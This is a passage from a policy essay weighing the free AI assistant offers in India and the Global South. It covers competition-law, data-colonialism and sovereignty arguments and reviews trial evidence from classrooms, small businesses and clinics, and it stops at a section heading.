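In *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, an interview in the German development magazine D+C, Arora supports the first two premises with examples. A child whose parents never went to school and cannot afford a tutor can get help with homework. Women in Afghanistan, whom the Taliban have shut out of education, can study. Gay people in the more than 60 countries that criminalise homosexuality can ask an assistant what they dare not ask a relative. In each case the alternative is no help at all, which makes an assistant's errors easier to accept. The premise is less secure for medicine, because someone who gets a wrong but reassuring answer may put off a clinic visit they would otherwise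 have made. Measuring how often that happens would require field trials.

In *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, Arora defends the fourth premise by criticizing the people who doubt it. She describes an aid-agency veteran who asked whether connecting more people would just feed the "data extraction machine". She thinks the question is paternalistic and assumes that people in Burundi need protection from risks that Europeans run every day. She also cites survey figures from Stanford University's AI Index, in which about 80% of respondents in China, Indonesia and Thailand were optimistic about AI's benefits, compared with about 40% in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. The polling firm behind those figures cautions that its online samples in several poorer countries are more urban and educated than the population, so they provide little evidence about the people the argument mainly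 concerns.

In a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten countries in Africa and South Asia, nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, its organisers wrote in Stuff. That is a good reason to take the respondents' wishes seriously, but it doesn't show that they have benefited.

Most of the successes in Arora's essay are also specialised tools, such as flood alerts in the Philippines and monsoon forecasts that she says helped 38 million Indian farmers. They show that AI can help poor people, but they don't show that a general assistant does. The argument is even weaker for the bundles. Mohit Chawdhry, a technology policy specialist, told The Secretariat that the Airtel deal gave top models to people who had never had them. But anyone with Airtel's data could already use a free tier, so the deal added only what a paid plan offers beyond that.

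Arora agrees with the critics on a good deal. She says in D+C that very few people control these platforms and that nobody has a meaningful way to hold them to account. She told Abdelsattar (2025), in *'Fear is a privilege'*, that poor countries should protect their data like gold and not give it away cheaply under the illusion of philanthropy. That warning fits a free subscription well. OpenAI accepts that advertising needs limits. When it announced ads in India, it said that advertisers would not see users' chats and that ads would not appear beside topics such as health and politics, according to IBTimes India.

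Critics reply that accepting a foreign assistant now makes a better arrangement less likely later. Students who get used to Gemini have little reason to try an Indian rival, whose developer may run out of money before the product is any good. Arora answers partly by recalling that she once asked a room of self-declared Marxists who among them did not use Microsoft, Apple, Google or Meta, and nobody raised a hand. This is a poor reply, because people who cannot avoid these companies are the critics' best evidence.

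In the interview with Abdelsattar, she also answers that an early lead need not last, because Chinese developers soon built competing models at a fraction of the cost and many of ChatGPT's rivals have released their models openly. An assistant that a government finishes in 2030 would also come too late for a pupil who takes exams next spring.

### The competition argument

Lawyers and economists who worry about market power can accept that users gain in the short run. Isha Suri, a lawyer, and Rajat Kathuria, an economist, wrote the fullest version of their case soon after the Airtel deal. Aarthi Sivanandh, a lawyer at AZB & Partners, and Abhineet Nayyar of the campaign group IT for Change added to it as the offers multiplied. They argue roughly as follows:

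1. People tend to stay with the first service that someone puts in front of them, even when they could easily switch.
2. A few operators reach most of India's mobile users, so an operator's choice of partner affects which assistant millions of people try first.
3. More users bring a developer more data and, later, more income. Small rivals cannot match a year or more of free service.
4. By the time a regulator can prove harm, the leader may be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

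Conclusion: regulators should examine these deals now and set conditions on them, without waiting for proof of harm.

The first premise has a long history in competition law. In *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition*, Suri and Kathuria cite the European Commission's 2004 decision against Microsoft for including its media player in Windows. Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the player, but hardly anyone bought it. This suggests that a late remedy does little, or perhaps that people did not mind having the player included. They also cite the Competition Commission of India's objection to Google requiring Android television manufacturers to pre-install its apps.

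Both cases involved a dominant company and software that was already on the device. Airtel's and Jio's customers had to open the operator's app and claim their subscription, so inertia worked against the offer as well as for it. Perplexity was also far from dominant.

On the second premise, Suri and Kathuria note that Perplexity became the most downloaded app in Apple's store after the Airtel deal, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini, so an operator can evidently get people to install an app. But Gemini's daily users in India rose by only 15%, to 17 million, in the early weeks of the Jio offer, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower published in the Khaleej Times. ChatGPT, which had no operator behind it, had 73 million. This is early evidence, because Jio had just begun its giveaway and had limited it to young customers at first. Still, operators do not appear to determine which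 assistant people use most.

The third premise covers data as well as money. The Leaflet's *"Free AI" for data* (2025), in an Indian legal magazine, describes the Airtel deal as an exchange in which users provide their questions and personal information. Sivanandh (2025), in *Big Tech meets Big Telecom*, adds that an operator already holds years of records about each customer. Combined with what people tell an assistant, those records could reveal their religion or politics. She wants operators to ask for consent to AI features separately from consent to the phone service. She also wants TRAI to extend its consumer protection standards to AI providers whose services come with a mobile plan.

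#### When to act

The fourth premise divides Indian officials from campaigners. The Competition Commission published a study of AI in late 2025 that favoured acting after someone has proved harm, and having companies audit themselves in the meantime. Nayyar argues that this approach suits digital markets badly because companies can run at a loss to lock in users, then move into neighbouring markets by bundling. A regulator that looks mainly at prices will also struggle to find anything wrong with a price of zero. He wants Parliament to take up a 2024 draft law that would place duties on large digital companies in advance, but two years later the government had not introduced it.

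Delay may also favour the companies because they can more easily afford to take part in the proceedings than users can. MediaNama (2024), a news site whose founder helped lead the campaign against Free Basics, told TRAI that operators could put far more resources into regulatory consultations than users could. It was writing about telecoms rules, but a case about assistants would presumably have the same imbalance.

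According to figures Nayyar cites from the Commission's study, only 3% of Indian AI start-ups develop foundation models, the large general models behind assistants, while about two-thirds build applications. This could mean that the free offers threaten few direct competitors, but Nayyar sees it as a sign that foreign companies already have too much control over what Indian firms can attempt. Application developers have reasons both to support and to oppose the offers, because cheap foreign models lower their costs but a free assistant may do the same job as a product they charge for.

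A defender of the Airtel deal would say it helped a small company challenge Google. Suri and Kathuria would welcome such a challenge but think it unlikely, since Perplexity relies on other companies' models and its investors include Jeff Bezos and Nvidia. Their argument is only half convincing, because a company can buy from its rivals and still take customers from them. Google's later deal with Jio is a better example of what they fear, since Google owns the model, the search engine and the Android system on most Indian phones.

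Jio's free launch in 2016 is a harder case for all three views. Bhatia and Palepu, in *Reliance Jio*, argued that its pricing might not count as predatory even though its behaviour was. TRAI changed its predatory pricing rule in 2018, which let Jio continue, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Penetrative pricing*. Data became cheap, but most of Jio's smaller rivals closed or merged. Whether that was good depends on how one weighs cheap service against the loss of competitors, and free assistants raise the same question.

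### Data colonialism

The competition argument does not depend on where a company comes from. It would apply equally if Jio gave away its own assistant and drove Indian rivals out of business. The colonial argument could hold even in a fiercely competitive market. Five American developers might compete for every Indian user while all of them train on Indian conversations and take the profits back to the United States.

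In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now appropriate human life in the form of data, much as colonial powers appropriated land and labour. A company first persuades people to carry on part of their lives through its platform, such as talking to friends or looking for work. It records what they do and treats the record as raw material free for the taking, as settlers treated inhabited land as empty. It then turns the data into profit on terms that users never negotiated. Couldry and Mejias mean the comparison literally. They accept that data companies do not use the physical violence of historical colonialism, but argue that the taking has the same function.

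Other scholars use similar words for rather different claims. Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) is about American power. Kwet argues that US corporations dominate poorer countries by owning the software, hardware and network connections on which those countries rely. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported AI systems carry their makers' assumptions and hold back products that Africans might develop for themselves. Kwet and Birhane published these works before ChatGPT existed. Applied to free assistants, the three accounts together give this argument:

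1. Colonial powers took resources from people who had little power to refuse, kept most of the gains, and called the arrangement progress.
2. A company that gives away an assistant collects a record of how people work, speak and think, on terms that users cannot negotiate. Refusing gets harder as schools and employers come to expect everyone to use one.
3. The company turns that record into better models and higher income, which belong to it and its shareholders. The country must then pay to use the results.
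4. The company presents the exchange as a gift, and its assistant spreads the assumptions of the place that made it.
5. Such a relationship is unjust even if each user gets something useful from it.

On this view, more competitors or a fairer price would not be enough. People need the power to decide whether companies may take their data at all, and what those companies may do with it.

Someone who accepts the colonial argument could still want a capable assistant in every village but object to the terms on which it is offered. Resolving that objection would take more than resolving the competition concerns, because a regulator could end every exclusive deal without changing who owns the models.

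Data differs from land in that a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, while a person whose conversation ends up in a training set still has whatever they learned from it. Supporters of the theory can reply that the harm lies in the power a company gains from many people's data together. That seems right, but it makes the third premise depend on how much the conversations are worth, which nobody outside the companies knows well.

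Arora finds the colonial label compelling but too simple. She told Abdelsattar that historical colonialism also relied on local elites, such as the maharajas who worked with the East India Company, and that governments and local elites today often share responsibility with foreign companies. Her point weakens the theory less than she suggests. If colonial rule always needed local partners, two large Indian operators giving out foreign assistants fit the pattern quite well.

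She also observes that many people see their own governments as a bigger obstacle than foreign technology companies. This is a more serious problem for Couldry and Mejias, because if people have good reason to prefer the foreign company, it is harder to say they have no real choice. Couldry and Mejias could answer that people may choose the better of two bad options and still have a claim against whoever set the terms.

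The pattern of offers is also a problem for any version of the argument that sets rich countries against poor ones. According to The Secretariat, Perplexity made similar deals with SoftBank in Japan, SK Telecom in South Korea and Deutsche Telekom in Germany. The BBC suggested that stricter rules in the European Union and South Korea would make free bundles harder to launch there at scale, but those rules evidently did not prevent the German and South Korean deals. Couldry and Mejias can account for these cases because they think companies, including Chinese ones, take data from people everywhere, in rich countries as well as poor ones. But this also means their theory explains less about what is special in the treatment of India.

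### State control

People usually call a national alternative sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds, hosts or controls itself. Definitions differ on how much of it the country must control. India's government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion, or $1.25 billion, over five years. Technological sovereignty is one of the mission's stated aims, and it funds shared computing, datasets and Indian models. The first company it selected to build a national language model was Sarvam AI, in Bengaluru.

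The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy calls for AI that Africans own and that serves African development, and it encourages member states to invest in data, computing and skills. Neither programme is a response to free subscriptions, which came later, but both rest on an argument that applies to them:

1. Schools, clinics and government offices will come to depend on AI, as they already depend on electricity and digital payments.
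2. A country that relies on foreign assistants may face higher prices, new terms or a loss of service because of decisions it cannot influence.
3. Foreign developers will do too little for languages and public services that bring in little money.
4. Only governments, alone or together, can pay for the computing and data that an alternative needs, and citizens can hold a government to account in ways they cannot hold a foreign company.

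Conclusion: governments should fund AI systems for their own countries and keep control of enough of them to manage without foreign providers.

Indian founders make a commercial version of this case. Ashutosh Singh of RevRag.AI said in Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India* that the country might come to rely too heavily on Western companies, whereas China had developed its own models. Ankush Sabharwal of CoRover.ai said that foreign companies serving India at scale should "build here, deploy here". *The Hidden Cost of Free AI*, by the Indian digital-safety group CyberPeace, warns that the free offers will win millions of users before local start-ups can catch up. The founders have an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and a successful Indian company could also become a gatekeeper.

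Supporters of state control concede in practice that few countries can do everything themselves. Reliance Industries described its plans as "sovereign compute" in an announcement that also included a promise of wider access to Google's AI chips. A data centre in India would give Indian courts authority over the building and the company that runs it, but would not secure the supply of chips. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI said that its free year of ChatGPT Go supported the IndiaAI Mission, though a foreign company's giveaway supports technological sovereignty only in a very loose sense.

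One practical objection is duplication. Lokmat Times' *Future of AI lies in practical public first tools* reports that a speaker named Mwalimu told a Carnegie summit it made little sense for countries to build similar language models separately. The African Union's continental strategy partly addresses this by allowing countries to share the cost, though each then has less control. Writing in D+C, Arora thinks Europe and India are right to reduce their dependence on American companies, but says they put a lot of effort into infrastructure and little into users. If people find a public tool awkward, they will go back to the commercial one and the government will have wasted its money.

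Political control is a more serious worry. The Afghan women and gay users in Arora's case for access need an assistant that their own governments do not run. Supporters can reply that a state may own the computers and fund the model without controlling its answers, much as some countries fund an independent public broadcaster. That works where courts and the press can protect the assistant's independence. Arora told Abdelsattar that fewer than 14% of countries are liberal democracies and that large technology companies can sometimes resist governments that the public cannot. But these companies can also give in, so foreign ownership is an unreliable protection.

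### Community control

A national assistant may serve the official language well and neglect the others. Many languages also cross borders, and some of their speakers have good reason to distrust the state. Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers founded in 2019, works on language technology for Africans by Africans, and its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues described how its members built translation systems and test data for more than 30 African languages. Many of those who took part had no formal training in the field. The case for this way of working is:

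1. The people who speak a language know best which texts are natural, which errors matter and what the technology should do.
2. Foreign companies and national governments both tend to neglect languages with few speakers or little political weight.
3. If outsiders collect and own recordings of a language, its speakers may have to buy back tools made from their own speech.

Conclusion: speakers should gather the data, decide who may use it and share in whatever it earns.

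Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, takes the third premise especially seriously. It built a speech recogniser from recordings that Māori speakers contributed, and it shares the data only for purposes that benefit Māori people. New Zealand is a rich country, but groups elsewhere often treat the project as a model.

Masakhane has generally published its work openly, which helps African researchers who could not pay for it. Anyone else can use it too, including the companies whose dominance community groups want to reduce. Lelapa AI, a South African company with close links to Masakhane, helped develop a compromise called the Esethu licence. It lets African developers use a dataset on easier terms than outside companies, whose payments go towards collecting more data. A licence like this works only if the owner can tell when a developer has broken it, which is difficult once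 the data is part of a large training set.

D+C contrasts Lelapa's grassroots approach with Sarvam's place in India's federal plans. The contrast is useful but imperfect, because both are companies. Private firms may well build most of the assistants called national or local. A better test of control is whether a government or community can stop a use it objects to.

Community groups concede that they cannot afford to train anything like ChatGPT or Gemini. They mostly make datasets, translators and speech tools, often by adapting models from large companies. Masakhane has also accepted funding from Google's charitable arm. Critics can fairly say that a farmer who wants help with a loan application needs a capable assistant more than a well-governed dataset. The groups' best reply is that no assistant will work well in the farmer's language until somebody collects good data, and that whoever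 collects it can bargain with the developers.

It is also hard to say who speaks for a language, because its speakers are divided by dialect, generation and faction. An elder's idea of proper use may exclude a young woman who wants advice about contraception. Te Hiku has an established institution and a shared political history to build on, while a language with tens of millions of speakers across several countries usually has neither.

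### Where the views part

Several of the disagreements are about facts:

- Does free access leave people better off than the free tier, a search engine or whatever else they would have used?
- When an offer ends, can users leave without much loss, and will they still have good alternatives?
- How much are users' conversations worth to developers, and do users understand what they are giving?
- How well do foreign assistants work in local languages, and can national or community projects do better?
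- Do the models favour the values of the countries that made them, and do users' own views change as a result?

Others are moral, and better measurements would not settle them:

- How much should the needs of people who could use an assistant today count against harm to competition or independence later?
- Can an exchange be exploitative when both sides gain from it?
- Who may consent to the use of a language or of a population's data: each speaker, a community body or the state?
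- Whose norms should an assistant follow when the user, the community and the government disagree?

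## Whether free access helps the people who get it

The case for free access depends on people ending up better off with an assistant than with a textbook, a search engine or a neighbour's advice. The obvious test is to give free subscriptions to a random half of a large group, leave everyone alone for a year, and compare the two halves' exam marks, earnings or health. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of any of the large Indian offers. Most researchers have instead tested supervised programmes, in which someone else chooses the task, sets aside the time, supplies the device and checks how people use it. People who claim a free subscription in an operator's app get none of this help.

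### Tutoring in West African schools

The most encouraging results come from schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria, for the World Bank. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana used through WhatsApp. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes the newest trial, which took place during maths lessons in Sierra Leone.

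All three teams measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The median education trial in poorer countries raises test scores by only 0.10 standard deviations, according to a review that De Simone and colleagues cite.

| | Nigeria | Ghana | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
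| Dates | June–July 2024 | February–August 2023 | October–December 2025 |
| Pupils enrolled | 1,328 in 9 schools | 637 in 11 schools | 1,763 in 12 schools |
| Assistant | Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4 | Rori | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro, in Guided Learning mode |
| Use | Twelve 90-minute sessions | Two half-hour sessions a week | About 15 hours over eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Normal lessons only | Normal lessons, no Rori in study hall | The same number of maths lessons, without Gemini |
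| Gain | 0.24 in English, 0.31 on the whole test | 0.36 in maths | 0.26 in maths |

The Nigerian pupils could spend up to 18 extra hours on English, while the comparison group had none. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the extra study time, and a good workbook might have produced part of it. Ghana's trial has a milder version of the same problem, because Rori added maths practice to normal lessons. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced half the ordinary maths lessons, so both groups had the same amount of maths. Google had an interest in the result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and paid an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. That makes this trial the best evidence of the three, although its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03, which is almost no effect, to 0.49, which would be a very large one.

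The Nigerian trial also lost a lot of pupils. Only 64% of the pupils who won a place took the final test, compared with 50% of those who didn't win one. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far this could have distorted the comparison and still found a gain in every case. But their overall result depends heavily on one large school, Idia College, and falls by half, to 0.16, without it. In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, but analysed the 477 pupils who took both tests as if each pupil had been assigned separately. This makes the result look more certain than it is, since one good head teacher could explain part of the difference. The trial in Sierra Leone kept most of its pupils, with 1,637 taking the final test, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials.

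De Simone and colleagues estimate that the Nigerian pupils learned as much as they normally would in one and a half to two years of school. That estimate reflects how little pupils learn in a normal year as much as it reflects the programme's effect. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of sessions, assuming every extra day helps as much as the first twelve did. The top of that range would exceed the two standard deviations that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported for one-to-one human tutoring in 1984, which is hard to believe for two computer sessions a week.

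GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, but free tiers now offer much better models, so a repeat of the Nigerian programme would give pupils more accurate help. Rori is a weaker guide to free assistants because it takes pupils through a fixed curriculum of more than 500 short lessons and uses language models partly to interpret their replies. The Sierra Leone trial is the most relevant to the Indian offers because its pupils began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Google was promoting when it launched its free plan with Jio.

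### From a classroom to a free app

In Sierra Leone, 69% of the pupils in Gemini classrooms used it for at least 12 hours, because their teachers built lessons around it. Google and Fab AI say that voluntary take-up of new tools and programmes often stays at around 5%. They estimate that 12 hours of use raises a pupil's score by 0.38 standard deviations. If 5% of pupils with a free subscription used it that much and gained as much, while the rest ignored it, the average gain would be about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for most trials to detect. A gain that small could still be worthwhile across tens of millions of pupils if each subscription cost little, but it is much smaller than the classroom result suggests.

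The assistant also behaved differently from an ordinary chat program. In Guided Learning mode, 76% of Gemini's messages contained a question to help the pupil take the next step, and only 2% contained a direct solution. Teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The Nigerian programme was similar, with prompts that set Copilot up as a tutor. A pupil at home can switch on a study mode, but can also switch it off when homework is due.

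Two other trials suggest that this guidance matters. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) randomly offered different chatbots to 2,440 secondary pupils. A chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share who completed a module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5 points. Even the tailored chatbot raised test scores by only 0.06 standard deviations.

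In Chile, researchers found that promoting a course assistant to university students increased its use but did not raise exam scores, while teaching students how to use it improved their learning. *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, from J-PAL, a network of economists who run trials on poverty, reports that nearly all of these students already used ChatGPT or a similar program. Chile is a high-income country, so these findings are only a rough guide to India. Still, they suggest that once most students have an assistant, another free subscription may add little by itself.

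### Practice and learning in Türkiye

The best-known warning about unrestricted use comes from an experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. It ran for four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the term's maths, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised problems on a topic and then took a test on it without assistance.

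The researchers divided the classes into three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with input from teachers and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils with only textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On the test, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, and the GPT Base group scored 17% lower.

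Bastani and colleagues think many pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. A pupil who copies the assistant's solution finishes the exercise but skips the step that would have taught the method. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the assistant was a great success. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented the loss, but the extra correct practice produced no visible gain on the test.

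This result shows pupils failing to learn something new over four sessions. People often cite it as evidence that AI erodes skills, but it would take a much longer study to show that adults who can already write a good letter or do their own accounts lose the ability after years of using an assistant. The study also used GPT-4, which made many mistakes in maths, while current free assistants handle most school problems reliably. Better answers should mean fewer pupils learn a wrong method, but they also make copying more tempting, so the harm could now be smaller or larger.

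Unguarded use does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied a new topic with or without an ordinary assistant. On an immediate test, those with the assistant scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A smaller advantage remained about a week later, when nobody could use the tool. Students with the assistant spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking for information.

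The type of task may explain much of the difference from Türkiye. A pupil can complete a maths exercise by copying the answer, but a student who wants to understand a topic has to read the explanation. According to the World Bank, about 10% of ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring or teaching, which could include requests for answers to copy as well as for explanations.

Members of the Turkish team have since studied teachers' use of AI, in a spring 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools. FutureEd reports that they released a draft paper, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", in June 2026. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks that teachers were using AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own, and that the results were not good enough. If he is right, the training and lesson guides that teachers received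 in the West African programmes may explain much of those programmes' success.

Relying on an assistant does a user less harm if the assistant is always available. Someone who has a free subscription for a year and then cannot afford to renew it loses the help, and may also have missed out on practice at doing the work themselves.

### Business advice in Kenya

The completed trial closest to a free app involved small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half, chosen at random, got access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, prompted to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half got a written training guide. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, about 80% of the entrepreneurs had never used generative AI, and those with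 the assistant could ask it anything at any time.

The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. But the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised it by more than 15% among those who had been doing well. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, provides stronger evidence for the difference between the two groups than for the exact result in either.

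Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. An assistant might suggest that a shopkeeper cut prices, advertise more and stock a new product. A shopkeeper with healthy margins can afford a discount, while one who is already losing money on each sale will lose more. The assistant had too little information about the business to distinguish these cases, and the weaker entrepreneurs were worse at judging for themselves which advice suited their business.

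This counts against the premise that an assistant which makes mistakes is better than no help at all. For the struggling businesses, it seems to have been worse than a training guide. Newer models give better advice than GPT-4 did and might gather more details about the business first. But that may not be enough, because much of the problem was how people chose among the suggestions, some of which were presumably good.

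### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Free help could matter most in health, which also has some of the most careful trials. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. As an officer types up a visit, Penda's AI Consult system sends the notes to a language model, which flags possible mistakes. The first large evaluation, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool.

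In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinical officers had the tool. They randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences among clinics and among officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

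The trial's results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none. So few patients did badly in either group that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. The model costs about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be good value.

Officers with the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, partly because officers often ignored good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged the advice in 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only a fifth of cases.

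A trial in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why better notes may not mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues studied 660 visits to two private clinics (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's original and revised plans, usually without knowing which was which.

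The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Because the 2025 Penda study also relied on doctors reading notes, it may have overstated the benefit to patients.

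In both countries, patients received the model's advice only through a trained person. The argument for free access is more often about people who have no clinician nearby and ask an AI assistant on their phone what to do about a child's fever. Neither trial included such people, so the trials can't show how often a wrong but reassuring answer leads them to delay a clinic visit.

### Who gains

In the classroom trials, stronger pupils generally gained more. In Sierra Leone, the effect of Gemini rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting maths score. If the relationship is a straight line, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one equally far below gained about 0.06. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains among stronger pupils and those from better-off homes, though poorer pupils benefited too. For many of the poorer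 pupils, the programme was one of their first experiences with a computer.

Short office tasks seem to produce the opposite pattern. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, asked people with more and less education to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution by email. An AI assistant narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the gap remained in a later exercise without it. The email task contained all the information people needed. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to supply the information themselves and judge the answer, which may be why the better ones pulled ahead.

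The evidence on gender is mixed. In Nigeria, girls gained more than boys, but De Simone and colleagues warn that one girls' school with low initial scores influenced this result. Women now make up nearly half of ChatGPT's users worldwide, according to the World Bank, but that average is a weak guide to the poorest countries, where fewer women can get online. In Tanzania, 24% of women and 37% of men say they have mobile internet access, according to *Bridging the AI Divide*, by BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University in Bangladesh.

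Many people cannot use an AI assistant, whatever their skills, because they have no phone. Fewer than half of adults in Sierra Leone own a mobile phone of any kind, according to Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything*. The operator Africell offers an assistant there called AfriGPT that works by text message on basic phones. It costs $0.44 a month or $0.03 a day, and some people buy a single day every few months and use it heavily. Even a few cents is an obstacle for them, so making the service free would probably increase use. The service would still be limited, because messages cannot exceed 160 characters and AfriGPT does not remember earlier ones. Levine and a colleague, Johanna Barop, are studying how people use it but have not yet measured its effects.

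### Trials of free, unsupervised access

In rural Rwanda, the charity GiveDirectly came close to testing free access for very poor people. It offered a ChatGPT-powered assistant on WhatsApp to 832 people who were receiving cash grants of about $1,000, and they could ask it anything. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* (GiveDirectly, 2026) describes questions about sick children, marriages and market prices, many of them sent late at night when no other service was open. This supports the claim that people will use an assistant for problems they cannot easily take to anyone else.

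GiveDirectly's pilot doesn't show that the assistant's answers helped, because it did not measure outcomes. The 21,000 messages over about six months work out to roughly one a week per person. The assistant was often poor in Kinyarwanda and knew little about local villages. Many participants had no smartphone before the pilot, so a free subscription alone would not have reached them. GiveDirectly plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the assistant, which would be a much better test.

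In a Tanzanian trial that is further along, Shreya Bhattacharya, Philip Roessler and Julieth Tibanywana assigned 3,000 current or aspiring business owners to four equal groups. One group could make up to five free, unsupervised calls a month for six months to Ask Viamo Anything, an assistant that answers spoken questions in Kiswahili and works on a basic phone. Another got recorded lessons on credit and business, a third got both, and the last got neither.

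The AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers plan to interview about 1,200 people. That is enough to detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, but they could easily miss a smaller one. Their main measures are borrowing, financial knowledge, and people's confidence and access to advice, and they treat income as exploratory. The trial is due to finish at the end of December 2026 and has no published results yet. In the group that got both services, the assistant's position in the phone menu has already greatly reduced access to it, so the researchers will rely mainly on the group that got the assistant alone.

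In Nigeria, the health organisation PATH has launched a trial of a similar free phone line for community health workers in Kano and Oyo states, according to its *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*. The trial should help show whether health workers without a computer or internet connection benefit from AI advice, but it will not show what happens when patients ask for advice themselves.

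None of these trials compares a paid plan with a standing free tier, the comparison that matters most for the Jio, Airtel and ChatGPT Go offers. Payal Arora's strongest examples, Afghan women who study in secret and gay people in countries that could imprison them, are also largely untested. A trial among either group would be difficult to run safely, so the case for helping them will probably still rest on interviews and on how few alternatives they have.

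The Indian offers could still provide some evidence. Before Jio dropped its age limit, it offered free Gemini only to customers aged 18 to 25. People just over the limit were much like those just under it but could not claim the subscription. With records from Jio and Google, researchers could compare the two groups' later use of assistants, and perhaps their exam results or earnings. The comparison would work best if many in the older group never claimed the offer after they became eligible.

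## Dependence on a free assistant and its provider

When a free subscription ends, the user can pay, go back to the free tier or try another assistant. If most people can make that choice easily, critics of the offers have much less to worry about.

People in this debate use "dependence" to mean three things. A user depends on an assistant if they keep opening it out of habit, because it is familiar, holds their old chats or has replaced another way of doing the job. A market depends on one firm if rivals can reach customers only through that firm's app or network. A country depends on foreign supply if a company or government abroad could cut off a service that its schools and offices need. India depends on American companies for ChatGPT and Gemini in this third sense, even if a student there switches between the two daily and isn't tied to either.

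### Perplexity's users after the Airtel offer

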